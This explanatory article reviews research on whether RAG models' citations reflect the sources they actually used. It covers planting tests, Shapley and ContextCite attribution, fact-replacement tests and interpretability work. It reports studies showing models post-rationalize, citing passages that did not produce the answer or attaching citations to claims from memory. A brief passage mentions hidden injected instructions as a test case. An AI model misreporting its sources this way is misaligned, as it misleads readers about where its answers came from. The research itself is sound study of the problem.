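A citation is correct if the source supports the claim, but it is faithful only if the model also used the source to produce the claim. A page that software finds after the model has answered cannot be a faithful citation, because it was not in the model's context.

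Suppose a user asks for the capital of Germany, and the system retrieves one document stating that the capital is Berlin and another stating that Berlin has the best nightlife. The model answers "Berlin" and cites the document about the capital. The citation is faithful if the model took its answer from that document. If the model instead produced "Berlin" from parametric memory and then picked a document that supported it, the citation is correct but unfaithful, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization. The answer and the link are the same in both cases, so a reader can't tell them apart by following the link. The reader might notice only if the model picks a bad source, for example by citing the nightlife document because it contains the word "Berlin".

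The definition is hard to apply when the model could have answered from either memory or the document. Wallat and colleagues reason that if someone altered the relevant fact in a faithfully cited document, the model should either change its answer or reach the same answer in another way, such as from memory. They left that test to future work because an outside observer cannot see whether the model reached its answer differently. Instead, they tested the requirement that adding irrelevant documents should not change a citation if the answer stays the same.

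### Planting words in the wrong document

The model they tested was Command R+, which has 104 billion weights and which the company Cohere trained specifically for RAG. They used 1,444 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real users' questions with answers in Wikipedia, and gave the model five Wikipedia passages for each. Command R+ marks the exact words that each citation covers, usually about four tokens. The experiment had four steps:

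1. Command R+ answers a question. Asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, it answers "Carl Weathers" and cites documents 1 and 2.
2. The researchers copy the cited words onto the end of another document. In this case they used a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, which then broke off mid-sentence with the actor's name.
3. Command R+ answers the question again with the altered document in its context.
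4. The researchers check whether it now cites the altered document for the same words.

The new answer still cited documents 1 and 2, but it also cited the Nixon passage, which contained the statement "Carl Weathers" but not the claim that Weathers played Apollo Creed. The 2024 preprint of *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* required a faithful source to support and affect the statement. The published version requires it to support and affect the claim, which makes it clearer why the Nixon passage does not qualify.

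The researchers planted words in three kinds of document: random ones, ones Command R+ had judged relevant but not cited, and ones it had cited for something else.

| Altered document | Trials | Original words reappeared | Altered document cited | Share of reappearances | Share of all trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1,344 | 936 | 116 | 12% | 9% |
| Relevant but uncited | 702 | 476 | 273 | 57% | 39% |
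| Cited for something else | 829 | 525 | 290 | 55% | 35% |

Wallat and colleagues report percentages of only the trials in which the original words reappeared, because the other trials had no matching statement whose citation they could compare. The last column includes those other trials in the total, so its figures are lower.

Neither column gives the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful. The abstract's figure of up to 57% unfaithful citations covers only trials in which the researchers had planted words in a relevant document and the original words reappeared. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) similarly describe the upper end of the range as coming from a condition designed to provoke the behaviour, not to estimate how common it is.

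The large gap between random and relevant documents suggests that Command R+ was not just matching words. If it had been, "Carl Weathers" should have worked almost as well at the end of Nixon's speech as at the end of a passage about boxing films. The comparison isn't perfect, because the researchers added each random document to the end of the list, but the other altered documents replaced their originals.

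They also checked whether the altered documents could have supplied the answer. They expected Command R+ to reproduce its original words almost never when given only the altered document, and more often when given documents it had originally cited. It did so in 14–21% of cases with the altered document and 30–43% with the cited ones. The difference supports their view that most altered documents did not contain the claim. But the low rate for the cited documents shows how much the model's wording varies when its context changes, which makes any comparison between two runs less certain.

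### A control without planting

If a model cites an altered document, the planted words may not be the reason, since it might have cited that document anyway. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, therefore repeated the experiment with a control, in which the model answers from the same context without the planted words. They subtract one rate from the other:

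$$\text{attributable rate} = P(\text{cites the document} \mid \text{words planted}) - P(\text{cites the document} \mid \text{no words planted})$$

They used a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with about 7 billion weights. They told it to answer only from five numbered passages and to end every sentence with exactly one citation. Qwen does not mark which words a citation covers, so they planted the sentence's longest run of four consecutive words, measured in characters.

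In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the Wikipedia article on Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited that summary instead, although the article on Ledger was still in its context. Command R+ could cite both the Nixon passage and the right documents, but Qwen had to choose one passage for each sentence.

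On Natural Questions, the model followed the words planted in relevant but uncited passages in 52 of 371 cases (14.0%). The control rate was 0 of 371, so the attributable rate is also 14.0 percentage points. The control rate was zero by design, because removing the planted words restored the original context exactly and the model always picked the most probable next token, so it repeated its original answer. The researchers had selected each passage because that answer did not cite it.

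The control matters much more for passages the model had already cited for something else. Suppose a researcher counts a success whenever the altered passage appears anywhere in the new answer. On Natural Questions, that happened in 58 of 69 cases (84.1%), which would look like overwhelming evidence of post-rationalization without the control. The control rate is 69 of 69, because the researchers had chosen only passages that the answer already cited. The attributable rate is therefore 84.1 − 100 = −15.9 points, and it could not have been positive however much the model post-rationalized, because the control rate was already 100%.

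That doesn't overturn the 55% that Wallat and colleagues found for such documents, because they counted only citations attached to the same words. When Khan and Bhuyan likewise counted only citations on the matching sentence, the result was positive again. The table gives the attributable rates for Qwen, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Relevant but uncited | Random | Already cited, counted anywhere | Already cited, same sentence only |
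|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 10.8 | −15.9 | 13.0 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 4.4 | −21.1 | 13.0 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 7.6 | −18.0 | 19.7 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 2.1 | −10.4 | 10.6 |

For already-cited passages, only RAGTruth has enough questions to give a reliable estimate. It uses web text and has longer answers, while the other datasets use Wikipedia. Khan and Bhuyan could not tell which difference explains RAGTruth's low rate for uncited passages, but a single rate cannot describe a model on every kind of material.

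For random passages, Khan and Bhuyan had to measure the control, because they had both swapped in a passage from a different question and planted words in it. Without the planted words, the models cited the swapped-in passage in only 17 of 7,625 cases across all the models tested. This makes it less likely that Wallat and colleagues' 12% for random documents resulted merely from adding a document, although Command R+ might have behaved differently.

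Khan and Bhuyan also kept cases in which the planted words did not reappear in the new answer. With nothing planted, the four words still reappeared in 60–74% of answers because the model had written them the first time. Wallat and colleagues observed a similar rate, 63–70%, after planting, so reappearance is not evidence that the planting worked.

The experiment compares four planted words with none. It has no control with four unrelated words, which might also have moved some citations. The researchers also always planted the words at the end of a passage, which could matter if models give extra weight to endings.

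Khan and Bhuyan describe roughly one citation in seven as unfaithful on Wikipedia-based questions. Like the 57%, this is the share of citations that moved after words were planted, so it does not measure how often citations are unfaithful in answers nobody has tampered with. On Natural Questions, 319 of 371 sentences did not follow the planted words.

### Does training for correct answers help?

Khan and Bhuyan ran the same test on three search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search. The agents' developers trained all three from the same Qwen model by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well, in this case mainly final answers that matched a reference. Training an agent to find correct answers might make it depend more on what it reads and so cite more faithfully. The table gives attributable rates for relevant but uncited passages.

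| Dataset | Original Qwen | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

None of the agents did reliably better than the original. R-Search did worse on all four datasets, but the difference was statistically significant only on RAGTruth. Khan and Bhuyan point out that the reward does not depend on whether the cited passage produced the sentence, so an agent can cite the wrong passage without reducing its reward.

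This is good evidence against a large improvement but not against a modest one. The smallest difference the study could reliably detect was about 7 points, which is half the original rate on Natural Questions, so it could have missed a reduction of a third. The study also didn't test a version of Qwen trained on the same data without reinforcement learning, so its results can't separate the effect of the rewards from that of the data.

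The fixed context limits the result further. To give every model the same evidence, Khan and Bhuyan turned off the agents' own searches and supplied five passages. This made the comparison fair but removed the ability the agents had trained for. Search-R1 replied "I don't know" to 42% of the Natural Questions items, compared with 30% for the original model, perhaps because it would normally have searched again. An agent that chooses its own queries might rely more on the results, but this experiment did not test that.

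Directly rewarding better use of evidence has had more success, though on different measures. In *Beyond Correctness*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025) used an AI judge to assess whether search agents' reasoning properly took into account the text they had just retrieved. One agent, Search-R1, scored only 0.56 out of 1 on a set of questions that require several documents. Adding rewards for faithful reasoning raised this kind of score by about 14%, and the answers also became more accurate. In *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewarded a 7-billion-weight Qwen model for citing the right documents and for reasoning that the documents supported. On the hardest of three datasets, the model's faithfulness score rose from 58% to 84%, about level with GPT-5-mini's 83%.

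These judges checked whether the reasoning was consistent and supported by the documents. A model that remembered the answer and then built a well-supported argument for it could score as highly as one that used the documents to reach it. Khan and Bhuyan suggest using the planting test in training and penalizing the model whenever a citation follows the planted words. Whether that would produce faithful citations depends on what the test measures.

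### What a moved citation shows

Two models could answer the question about the Joker in different ways. One takes the name from the article on Heath Ledger, then picks its citation by looking for a passage with the same words. The other produces the name from memory, then looks for a passage that supports the whole claim. Planted words could make the first model switch its citation to the cartoon, even though its original citation was faithful. The second model would still cite the article on Ledger and pass the test, even though it post-rationalized its citation both times.

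A moved citation therefore shows something about how the model picks citations, but not where the original answer came from. Likewise, training a model to resist planted words might only teach it to choose supporting passages more carefully.

The first model also shows that a citation can meet Wallat and colleagues' definition of faithfulness but fail their test. Its original citation meets all three conditions, since the article was in the context, supported the claim and caused the answer. Yet the model cites a different passage when someone adds irrelevant words to it, which Wallat and colleagues say should not happen with a faithful citation. The original citation was faithful partly by luck, since those words happened not to be in the other passage.

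Two other studies support the view that citations follow surface wording at least some of the time. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (Van Dort and Heuss, 2026) examined the internals of a small Llama model and found that its decision to cite relied heavily on matching names between the question and the document. Abbas and colleagues tested where answers come from by replacing a figure throughout the retrieved passages and checking whether the model still gave the original one. In their view, planting detects a citation the model attached without support, while their own test detects an answer it produced without the context. For the same Qwen model that Khan and Bhuyan used, they attributed 8.2% of the answers they could classify to memory. The questions differed, so that figure can't be subtracted from the 14.0%, but the two tests need not pick out the same cases.

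Khan and Bhuyan raise a more charitable reading of their own results. The altered passage does contain the planted words of the claim, and the model was instructed to answer only from the passages, so it might have cited that passage because it was following instructions, not post-rationalizing. They did not check cases by hand to see how often this reading fits. It is weak for the passage about Nixon, where an actor's name at the end of a broken sentence gives no information about *Rocky*. It is stronger for the cartoon, because "Heath Ledger plays the" at the end of a plot summary about the Joker comes close to stating the claim.

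Neither reading makes the citation good evidence of where the answer came from. If pasting in a few words can move the citation while the answer and the original source stay the same, then where it points does not depend only on which passage the model used. A reader who opened the cartoon passage would find words from the answer there and might well be satisfied. Wallat and colleagues suggest that a model answering from memory should either leave out the citation or give "model memory" as its source. That would be more honest than a post-rationalized link, but the model would have to distinguish reliably between answering from memory and answering from a source, and the planting test cannot establish that it does.

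### Larger and commercial models

Command R+ and Qwen2.5-7B are both well behind current commercial models, and no one seems to have published a repeat of the planting test on a newer or larger model. The result would be hard to predict. Abbas and colleagues found that the share of answers from memory rose from 1.2% in the smallest Qwen2.5 model they tested to 13.3% in the largest, which has 14 billion weights, but they tested no closed models. A stronger model might answer from memory more often and also be better at finding a passage that supports the answer. It would then do better on the planting test even though it post-rationalized more.

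*What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) gave models eight real sources for each of 100 questions and varied the order. ChatGPT's model cited the same source in 60% of answers when that source came first and 43% when it came last. Gemini's rate stayed between 57% and 59% in every position. So a source's content does not fully determine whether ChatGPT cites it. But order might also affect which source the model uses, in which case the citations could still be faithful.

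Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *CITECHOICE*, saved GPT-5.4's web searches, then changed one thing at a time and had the model write its final answers again. They compared a source written in continuous prose with a version that used headings and lists. Both versions kept the same facts, although some wording differed. The structured version received 0.50 more citations per answer on average, but the total number of citations did not rise. Like the planting test, this shows that presentation can affect which source the model credits, but Selvam and Ghosh make no claim about which source it relied on.

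GPT-5.4 cited 85.1% of the documents that first appeared at the top of its search results and 42.8% of those in fifth place. When Selvam and Ghosh swapped the order of two documents that supported the same fact, the effect of position was only 7.9 points, and it was zero in a further check. Much of the original gap may reflect search engines putting better pages first, so simple comparisons of position may overstate its effect.

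*DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) concludes that leading models answered scientific questions mostly from what they had learned in training. GPT-5.5 scored 0.417 on what the paper calls citation faithfulness, while a pipeline that declined to answer when its documents were insufficient scored 0.758. But this measure tests whether the retrieved text supports the answer, which is citation correctness. A low score could mean that the model relied on its training, but it could also mean that the model used its sources and misreported them.

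Repeating the planting test on a commercial model will require a stricter control. Khan and Bhuyan could expect a rate of zero for uncited passages because their model always gave the same answer to the same input. When Selvam and Ghosh reran GPT-5.4 on identical input, 15% of its decisions about whether to cite a given source changed. A fair test would run each question many times with the planted words and many times without them.

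## Can the influence of a source on an answer be measured?

Other methods also run the model many times but ignore its citations. Researchers change the context, run the model again and measure how the answer changes, much as LIME does with the words of an email. These methods aim for contributive attribution, so a passage can score highly even if the model never cited it.

### Removing one passage at a time

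The simplest of these methods, leave-one-out, removes each passage in turn. Let $N$ be the set of all the retrieved passages, and let $v(S)$ be the probability that the model gives its original answer when its context contains only the passages in $S$. The score of passage $i$ is

$$\text{LOO}(i) = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

Suppose a user asks when a village brewery opened, and the date is too obscure for the model to have learned in training. With all the retrieved passages, the model gives the right year with a probability of 0.9. Without the passage from the brewery's website, the probability falls to 0.1, so that passage's influence score is the difference, 0.8. A citation alone doesn't show what the model would have answered without the source.

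Now suppose that a second passage, from a local newspaper, also gives the year. To keep the numbers simple, let the probability be 1 if the model has either passage and 0 if it has neither. Removing just one passage leaves the probability at 1 because the other still gives the year. Both passages therefore score 0, even though the model needed one of them to answer.

Shapley values solve this problem by averaging a passage's effect over every order in which someone could add the passages to an empty context. For $n$ passages, the formula is

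$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is what passage $i$ adds to the passages already in $S$, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those passages come before $i$. For the website, the calculation has two rows:

| Already in the context | Share of orders | Probability before adding the website | Probability after | Share × gain |
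|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| The newspaper | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The website's value is therefore 1/2. The newspaper's is also 1/2, and together they account for the whole effect.

*Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) uses Shapley values to divide revenue among the documents behind an AI summary. The values add up to the summary's total value, documents that contribute equally to every combination receive equal values, and a document that never adds anything receives zero. Only Shapley's formula meets these three conditions and a fourth standard one. An equal split is a fair way to pay the website and the newspaper, but it is a weaker explanation of the answer. The split follows from the equal-treatment condition, and the model may have taken the year only from the website.

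Shapley values also take a lot of computation. Five passages have 32 possible combinations, ten have 1,024 and twenty have more than a million. Nematov, Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Source Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, point out that every evaluation requires a compute-intensive call to the model, and they compare exact values with less demanding approximations. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) considers the exact calculation feasible only for a few documents. It adds that documents collected for the same query tend to overlap, so treating them as independent is unrealistic.

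A tool can also report sets of passages instead of scores. *RAGE Against the Machine* (Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that looks for the smallest set of sources whose removal changes the answer, or the smallest set that is enough to produce it. For the brewery, the first search would return both passages together and the second would return either one alone. These results show that the passages are interchangeable, which scores of zero each or one half each would not show.

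### How often facts have copies

Duplicates are a problem in practice. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) examined 420 questions from two benchmarks about long documents such as company reports. In one benchmark, 19.5% of the test questions relied on a fact that also appeared outside the location listed as the evidence. In the other, 28% of questions came with an extra passage or image that supplied a required fact by itself. Claude did the original annotation, and two human reviewers who checked a sample found that its errors were mostly missed copies, so the true rates may be higher.

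Yuan and colleagues then covered parts of the pages with grey boxes and asked four models the questions again. GPT-6.1 Sol had correctly answered 32 questions whose facts had copies. It still answered 30 of them correctly when only the listed evidence was covered, but 17 when every copy they had found was covered. For 13 of the 32 questions, a test that removed one location would have made that location look unnecessary, although the answer depended on the fact being somewhere in the document. Across the four models, this happened for 41–56% of correct answers. Covering random lines of the same total area had much less effect. The samples are small, at 25 to 32 answers per model, and the researchers selected questions whose facts had copies, so the percentages don't apply to questions in general.

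Covering every copy of a fact shows whether the answer depends on that fact, but Yuan and colleagues note that no combination of covered copies could show which copy the model used.

### ContextCite

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *CONTEXTCITE*, found a way to estimate the influence of many sources without testing each one separately. Their method, ContextCite, works like this:

1. Split the context into sources, usually single sentences.
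2. Make a few dozen versions of the context, leaving out each sentence at random with a probability of one half.
3. For each version, calculate the probability that the model would produce its original response.
4. Fit a linear formula that predicts this probability from which sentences are present.

If $p$ is the probability of the original response and $z_i$ is 1 when sentence $i$ is present and 0 when it is absent, the formula is

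$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} \approx b + w_1 z_1 + w_2 z_2 + \cdots + w_d z_d$$

The left side is the log-odds of the response, which, unlike a probability, is not limited to values between 0 and 1. The weight $w_i$ is the score of sentence $i$. Cohen-Wang and colleagues fit the weights with LASSO, a method that sets most of them to exactly zero. LASSO suits this problem because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences, and it is the reason 32 versions were enough for a context of 98 sentences. The result is a sparse surrogate model much like LIME's, except that ContextCite counts every version equally instead of favouring those closest to the original.

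In one example, Llama-3-70B was asked which artist had worked with King Crimson and also released a solo album in 2011. It answered Steven Wilson and named the album *Grace for Drowning*. The answer required two facts, and the sentences containing them scored highest. The sentence with the album's release date scored 7.96, which corresponds to making the odds of that response about 2,900 times higher, and the sentence listing King Crimson among Wilson's collaborators scored 5.17.

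Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, using Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. They measured how far the probability of the response fell when they removed the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences. They also checked whether the scores correctly ranked the effects of removing random groups of sentences. With 32 versions of the context, ContextCite consistently matched or outperformed leave-one-out, similarity of meaning and two measures from inside the model. One of these, the model's attention to each sentence, came close with Llama but did poorly with Phi-3-mini.

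ContextCite is based on removing sentences, and these tests judge it by how well it predicts the effects of removing them. This is only partly circular, because ContextCite has to predict the effects of combinations it has not seen. A surrogate that does so is an accurate proxy for the model in this limited respect, whereas a citation does not predict how removing sentences would affect the answer.

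A further test used text known to have affected the output. Attackers can hide instructions in a web page to take control of a chatbot that reads it. In 90 of 91 successful attacks of this kind on Llama-3-8B, ContextCite ranked the hidden instruction as the most influential source. In two much smaller sets of attacks on Phi-3-mini, it did so 90% and 85% of the time. This is good evidence that ContextCite can find a cause, but the cases were favourable because each instruction appeared only once and the model would not have produced the attacker's output from memory.

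Influence is harder to measure for ordinary facts, which often appear in several sources. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expected that a linear formula might fail when many sources contain the same information, and a short calculation shows how. With two copies of a fact, an equally weighted linear fit gives each copy half the weight that a single copy would have, which matches the Shapley values. With five copies, each gets a fifth of the credit under Shapley but only a sixteenth under the linear fit, because a copy makes a difference only when the other four are missing, which happens in one case in sixteen. LASSO may then reduce this small weight to zero.

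Yuan and colleagues observed this kind of dilution when they ran ContextCite with a small Qwen model. When a fact had copies, the block of text listed as its evidence scored about a third of what it otherwise would have, and its average rank fell from 2.7 to 13.0. All the copies together scored about as much as a single source normally would. A user who looked only at the highest-scoring source could therefore miss a fact that the answer depended on.

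ContextCite can also give low scores to passages stating facts the model already knows, such as the Moon's diameter, even if the model took the fact from the passage. The model's parametric memory acts as another copy of the passage, which removing text from the context doesn't remove.

Sentences that depend on each other cause two smaller problems. If a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", ContextCite may find no source for the second sentence, because the model can work out the age from the first. Removing a sentence from the source text can also change the meaning of the next one, for example by making "he" refer to a different person. With 32 versions, explaining a response also takes about 32 times as much computation as writing it.

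### Looking at the model's internals

MIRAGE needs fewer runs because it uses the model's probabilities and gradients. A gradient measures how much a small change in one part of a network's input would change the output. Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024) present the two-step method in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*.

First, MIRAGE finds the words in the answer that depend on the context. For each token, it compares the model's probabilities with and without the retrieved passages, using a measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

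$$m_i = \text{KL}\left(P^{\,i}_{\text{with passages}} \,\|\, P^{\,i}_{\text{without passages}}\right)$$

Suppose the model writes "The brewery opened in 1887", and we treat each token as a choice between that token and anything else. If the passages raise the probability of "1887" from 0.01 to 0.9, the divergence is 3.8. If they raise the probability of "The" from 0.5 to 0.6, the divergence is only 0.02. MIRAGE keeps tokens like "1887" and drops tokens like "The".

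Second, it looks for the words in the passages that were responsible. It takes the token the model wrote and the token that would have been most likely without the passages, and uses gradients to measure how sensitive the difference between their probabilities is to each word in the context. It then cites the documents containing the highest-scoring words, such as the top 5%.

On 1,144 test examples in five languages, MIRAGE agreed with human annotators 83.4% of the time, or 86.7% after Qi and colleagues tuned it on other annotated examples. An entailment model working from machine translations reached 84.2%. On longer answers by the model Zephyr, MIRAGE scored 45.6 out of 100 for citation quality, compared with 30.6 for Zephyr's own citations. With Llama 2, the gain was small, from 26.0 to 27.6.

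These results are less relevant to influence than they look. The annotators judged whether a document supported the answer, and an entailment model checked the longer answers for the same thing. Both tests therefore measure citation correctness, whereas MIRAGE is meant to identify what the model used. A method that identified the model's sources perfectly would lose points whenever the model had used a source that did not support its answer.

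The same problem affects one of Qi and colleagues' examples. Zephyr wrote that entering a code on a keypad can prevent false alarms, and cited a document stating that the code stops an alarm after it has gone off. MIRAGE did not attribute the sentence to any document. Qi and colleagues consider this correct because the document does not support the sentence. But Zephyr might have misinterpreted the document, in which case the document did influence the sentence. Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out that finding misinterpreted sources is one of the main uses of contributive attribution.

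MIRAGE also requires access to the model's internals, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial chatbots. Qi and colleagues tested it only on models with up to 7 billion weights. They warn that it can produce redundant citations when several documents repeat the same information.

### Scoring citations and influence separately

A system can also report citation quality and influence separately. *ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) scores whether the answer is right, whether the cited documents match the benchmark's listed evidence, and whether removing a document changes the output. On 7,405 questions that require facts from more than one document, a Qwen model with 3 billion weights answered 53.5% correctly and scored 71.6% for citing the right documents. The model often found the right evidence but answered incorrectly, and a single combined score would not show this.

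Faizan and Alharthi did not measure influence on the full set because it would have taken about eleven runs per question. They give one worked example, in which the model correctly answered that the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality and cited exactly the two documents that the benchmark lists. After removing each of the ten retrieved documents in turn, they classified one cited document as influential and the other as weak. They also classified seven uncited documents as influential.

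This looks like a striking gap between citation and influence, but the measure is too crude to establish one. Without access to the model's probabilities, Faizan and Alharthi calculated

$$\text{influence} = 0.8 \times (\text{change in the answer's words}) + 0.2 \times (\text{change in the citations})$$

where each change runs from 0 to 1. An answer that means the same but uses different words therefore counts as a large change. The average influence in the example was 0.97. If that average covers all ten documents, none can have scored below 0.7, including the cited document they classified as weak. The model seems to have reworded its answer almost completely whichever document was missing. The cutoff also depended on the median score for the question, so about half the documents or more would normally count as influential. Faizan and Alharthi acknowledge that the example doesn't establish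 causal dependence at the level of individual tokens. Separating the scores is a good idea, but it needs a better measure of influence.

### Replacing a fact

Researchers can't delete a model's parametric memory, but they can make the retrieved passages contradict it. Abbas and colleagues take a figure from the model's answer, usually a year, replace it with a false one throughout the passages, and ask the question again. If the model reports the false figure, it depended on the passages. If it repeats the original figure, it depended on its memory.

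For example, the model Qwen2.5-7B had to identify an actor in *Smokey and the Bandit*. The edited passages dated the film to 1952, but the model wrote the correct year, 1977, and cited three of them. When the researchers changed the first iPhone's release year to 1967, the same model wrote that Apple had released it on June 29, 1967. That date is wrong, but it comes from the passages, so its citation is more faithful than the citation for the film's correct date.

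The main test used 800 factual questions with five passages each. The number at the end of each model's name is its approximate size in billions of weights.

| Model | Claims from memory | Memory claims with a citation | Passage claims with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 100% | 96% |
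| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% | 94% | 98% |

The four largest models were about as likely to cite sources for claims from memory as for claims from the passages. A reader therefore can't treat a citation as a sign that the model used the passages. The type of model mattered at least as much as its size. Llama-3.1-8B relied on memory about twice as often as the Qwen model closest to it in size.

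These rates depend on how far the new figure is from the true one. When Abbas and colleagues shifted a year by two to five years, Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory 4.6% of the time. The rate was 8.2% for their usual shift of 18 to 40 years and 16.3% for a shift of 120 to 200 years. Rejecting an impossible date is reasonable, so the test partly measures resistance to implausible evidence. The smallest shift is probably closest to normal use. The rate also rose from 5.4% with no example answers in the prompt to 12.6% with four.

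The researchers also corrected a mistake in their method. At first they edited the text of the passages but not the titles. A passage called "2016 Summer Olympics" could then give "2029" in its text, and a model that took "2016" from the title would appear to have used its memory. They noticed this when human annotators disagreed with 18 of 97 automatic labels, 15 of them for this reason. Correcting the mistake reduced the rate from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama. The same mistake would be easy to make in other tests that replace facts.

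Qwen2.5-14B often flagged the edits. When the passages dated the last season of the television series *Jersey Shore* to 2029, its answer gave that year but added that the dates seemed unusually high and might be an error. In about a quarter of its cases, it gave both figures and disputed the source. Qwen2.5-7B did this once. Abbas and colleagues count such answers as coming from the passages, and excluding them would raise Qwen2.5-14B's memory rate from 13.3% to 20.0%. These answers help readers see that the source and the model conflict, but they make the test harder to interpret. Stronger models may flag such edits even more often.

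### Detecting answers from memory

Rerunning every question with false facts is slow, so Abbas and colleagues looked for a faster way to detect claims a model made from memory. They scored ten methods by the probability that each ranks a random claim from memory as more suspicious than a random claim from the passages. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The averages below cover all six models.

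| What the method measures | Average score |
|---|---|
| How much the passages change the model's probabilities at the disputed figure (two methods) | 0.79 |
| How much they change its probabilities over the whole sentence (two methods) | 0.67–0.70 |
| The effect of removing or isolating passages (four methods, including leave-one-out) | 0.59–0.67 |
| Whether a passage supports the claim, according to an entailment model | 0.51 |
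| TrustMargin, which weighs memory against evidence by their likelihoods | 0.46 |

They also ran ContextCite on Qwen2.5-7B, where it scored 0.51. That is a poor result for a method designed to find causes, but ContextCite measures how much each passage contributes to the answer, not whether the answer came from memory. It can give passages low scores because the model already knew the fact or because several passages repeated it.

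Abbas and colleagues argue that checking whether a cited passage supports a claim cannot detect claims from memory, since a model that answers from memory will cite a passage that agrees with its answer. This is convincing for ordinary passages, where even a perfect checker would find support whether the claim came from memory or from the passage. But it doesn't explain the result of their experiment, in which the edited passages contradicted the claims from memory. None of the passages cited for Qwen2.5-7B's 35 such claims contained the figure the model gave, so a perfect checker would have caught all 35. The entailment model they used to check support instead rated these claims as better supported, on average, than claims from the passages. So the experiment also shows that entailment models can overlook a wrong number. Three other entailment models did no better, which is a reason for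 caution about the many citation scores that depend on such models.

The best methods have a different weakness, because they detect which facts the model can recall. Without any passages, Qwen2.5-7B could produce the right figure for 220 of the claims. In the main test, it answered from memory for only 29 of these and followed the edited passages for the other 191. For the 205 claims whose figure it could not recall, it gave the original figure 6 times. Being able to recall a fact makes an answer from memory more likely but usually doesn't determine the answer. When Abbas and colleagues looked only at claims whose figure the model could recall, the score of their best method for this model fell from 0.78 to 0.65.

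The method is too inaccurate for a warning label because, at best, only 45% of the claims it flagged came from memory. Abbas and colleagues conclude that separating the information stored in a model from the information it used to answer is still an open problem.

Abbas and colleagues' own test does not completely solve this problem either. If a model follows a false date in the passages, its answer depends on them when they conflict with its memory. In normal use, the passages and the model's memory usually agree, and the model may draw on both. The test also covers only claims with figures, and the researchers had to discard between 19% and 24% of cases because the new answer gave neither the original figure nor the false one. The test is still the best available evidence on how often answers come from memory, because the researchers changed the source and observed the result.

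### Inside the decision to cite

Van Dort and Heuss looked for the parts of a network that make it add a citation. They used activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a model into another to see which ones change its behaviour. Anthropic intervened in a similar way when it replaced Texas with California.

Van Dort and Heuss gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct simple questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" and ran each one twice. In the first run, the context contained a relevant document, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda." In the second, it contained an unrelated fact with the same sentence structure. They told the model to cite the document only if it was relevant, and otherwise to answer from its own knowledge. After the answer, the model could either open a citation with a square bracket or end the sentence with a full stop. They measured its preference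 as the difference $D$ between its raw scores for these two tokens.

They then copied one internal value from the relevant run into the unrelated run and calculated how much of the preference for citing it restored:

$$\text{score} = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{unrelated}}}{D_{\text{relevant}} - D_{\text{unrelated}}}$$

Suppose the difference is 4 in the relevant run and −2 in the unrelated run. If copying a value raises −2 to 1, the score is 3/6, so that value restored half of the preference. They also copied values from the unrelated run into the relevant one to see which ones were necessary for the citation.

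No single component controlled the decision. An early processing layer acted on the word "Uganda" in the document, and the effect carried over to the same word in the question. Although the question was identical in both runs, changing the model's internal value at that word was enough to restore or break the citation. This value seems to mark Uganda as a country the document mentions. Many attention heads (components that move information between words) in the middle of the network also contributed. Disrupting one of them, head 8 in layer 15, removed more than 60% of the preference for citing, but restoring any single head typically recovered only 10–30%. Later components, including head 13 in layer 24, then pushed the output towards the bracket rather than the full stop.

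From these results, van Dort and Heuss conclude that citing relies heavily on matching names. They also think that citing may run in parallel to answering. If the model cited a document because it had taken the answer from it, they would expect the model's internal representation of the answer to be central to the decision to cite, but that representation was not among the strongest influences. Their attempts to control citing also support this idea. When they multiplied the outputs of the relevant components by 1.2, the model added more than 90% of the citations it had previously missed, while the correctness of its answers barely changed. An engineer could therefore add citations to a system's answers without making the system rely more on its documents.

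The evidence suggests separate processes but is incomplete, because van Dort and Heuss did not map how the model produced its answers. The two processes might share components that they did not look for. The model might also be matching names rather than reading the content, since the unrelated document differed from the relevant one in both its subject and its facts. A document that mentioned Uganda but not its capital would be a better test.

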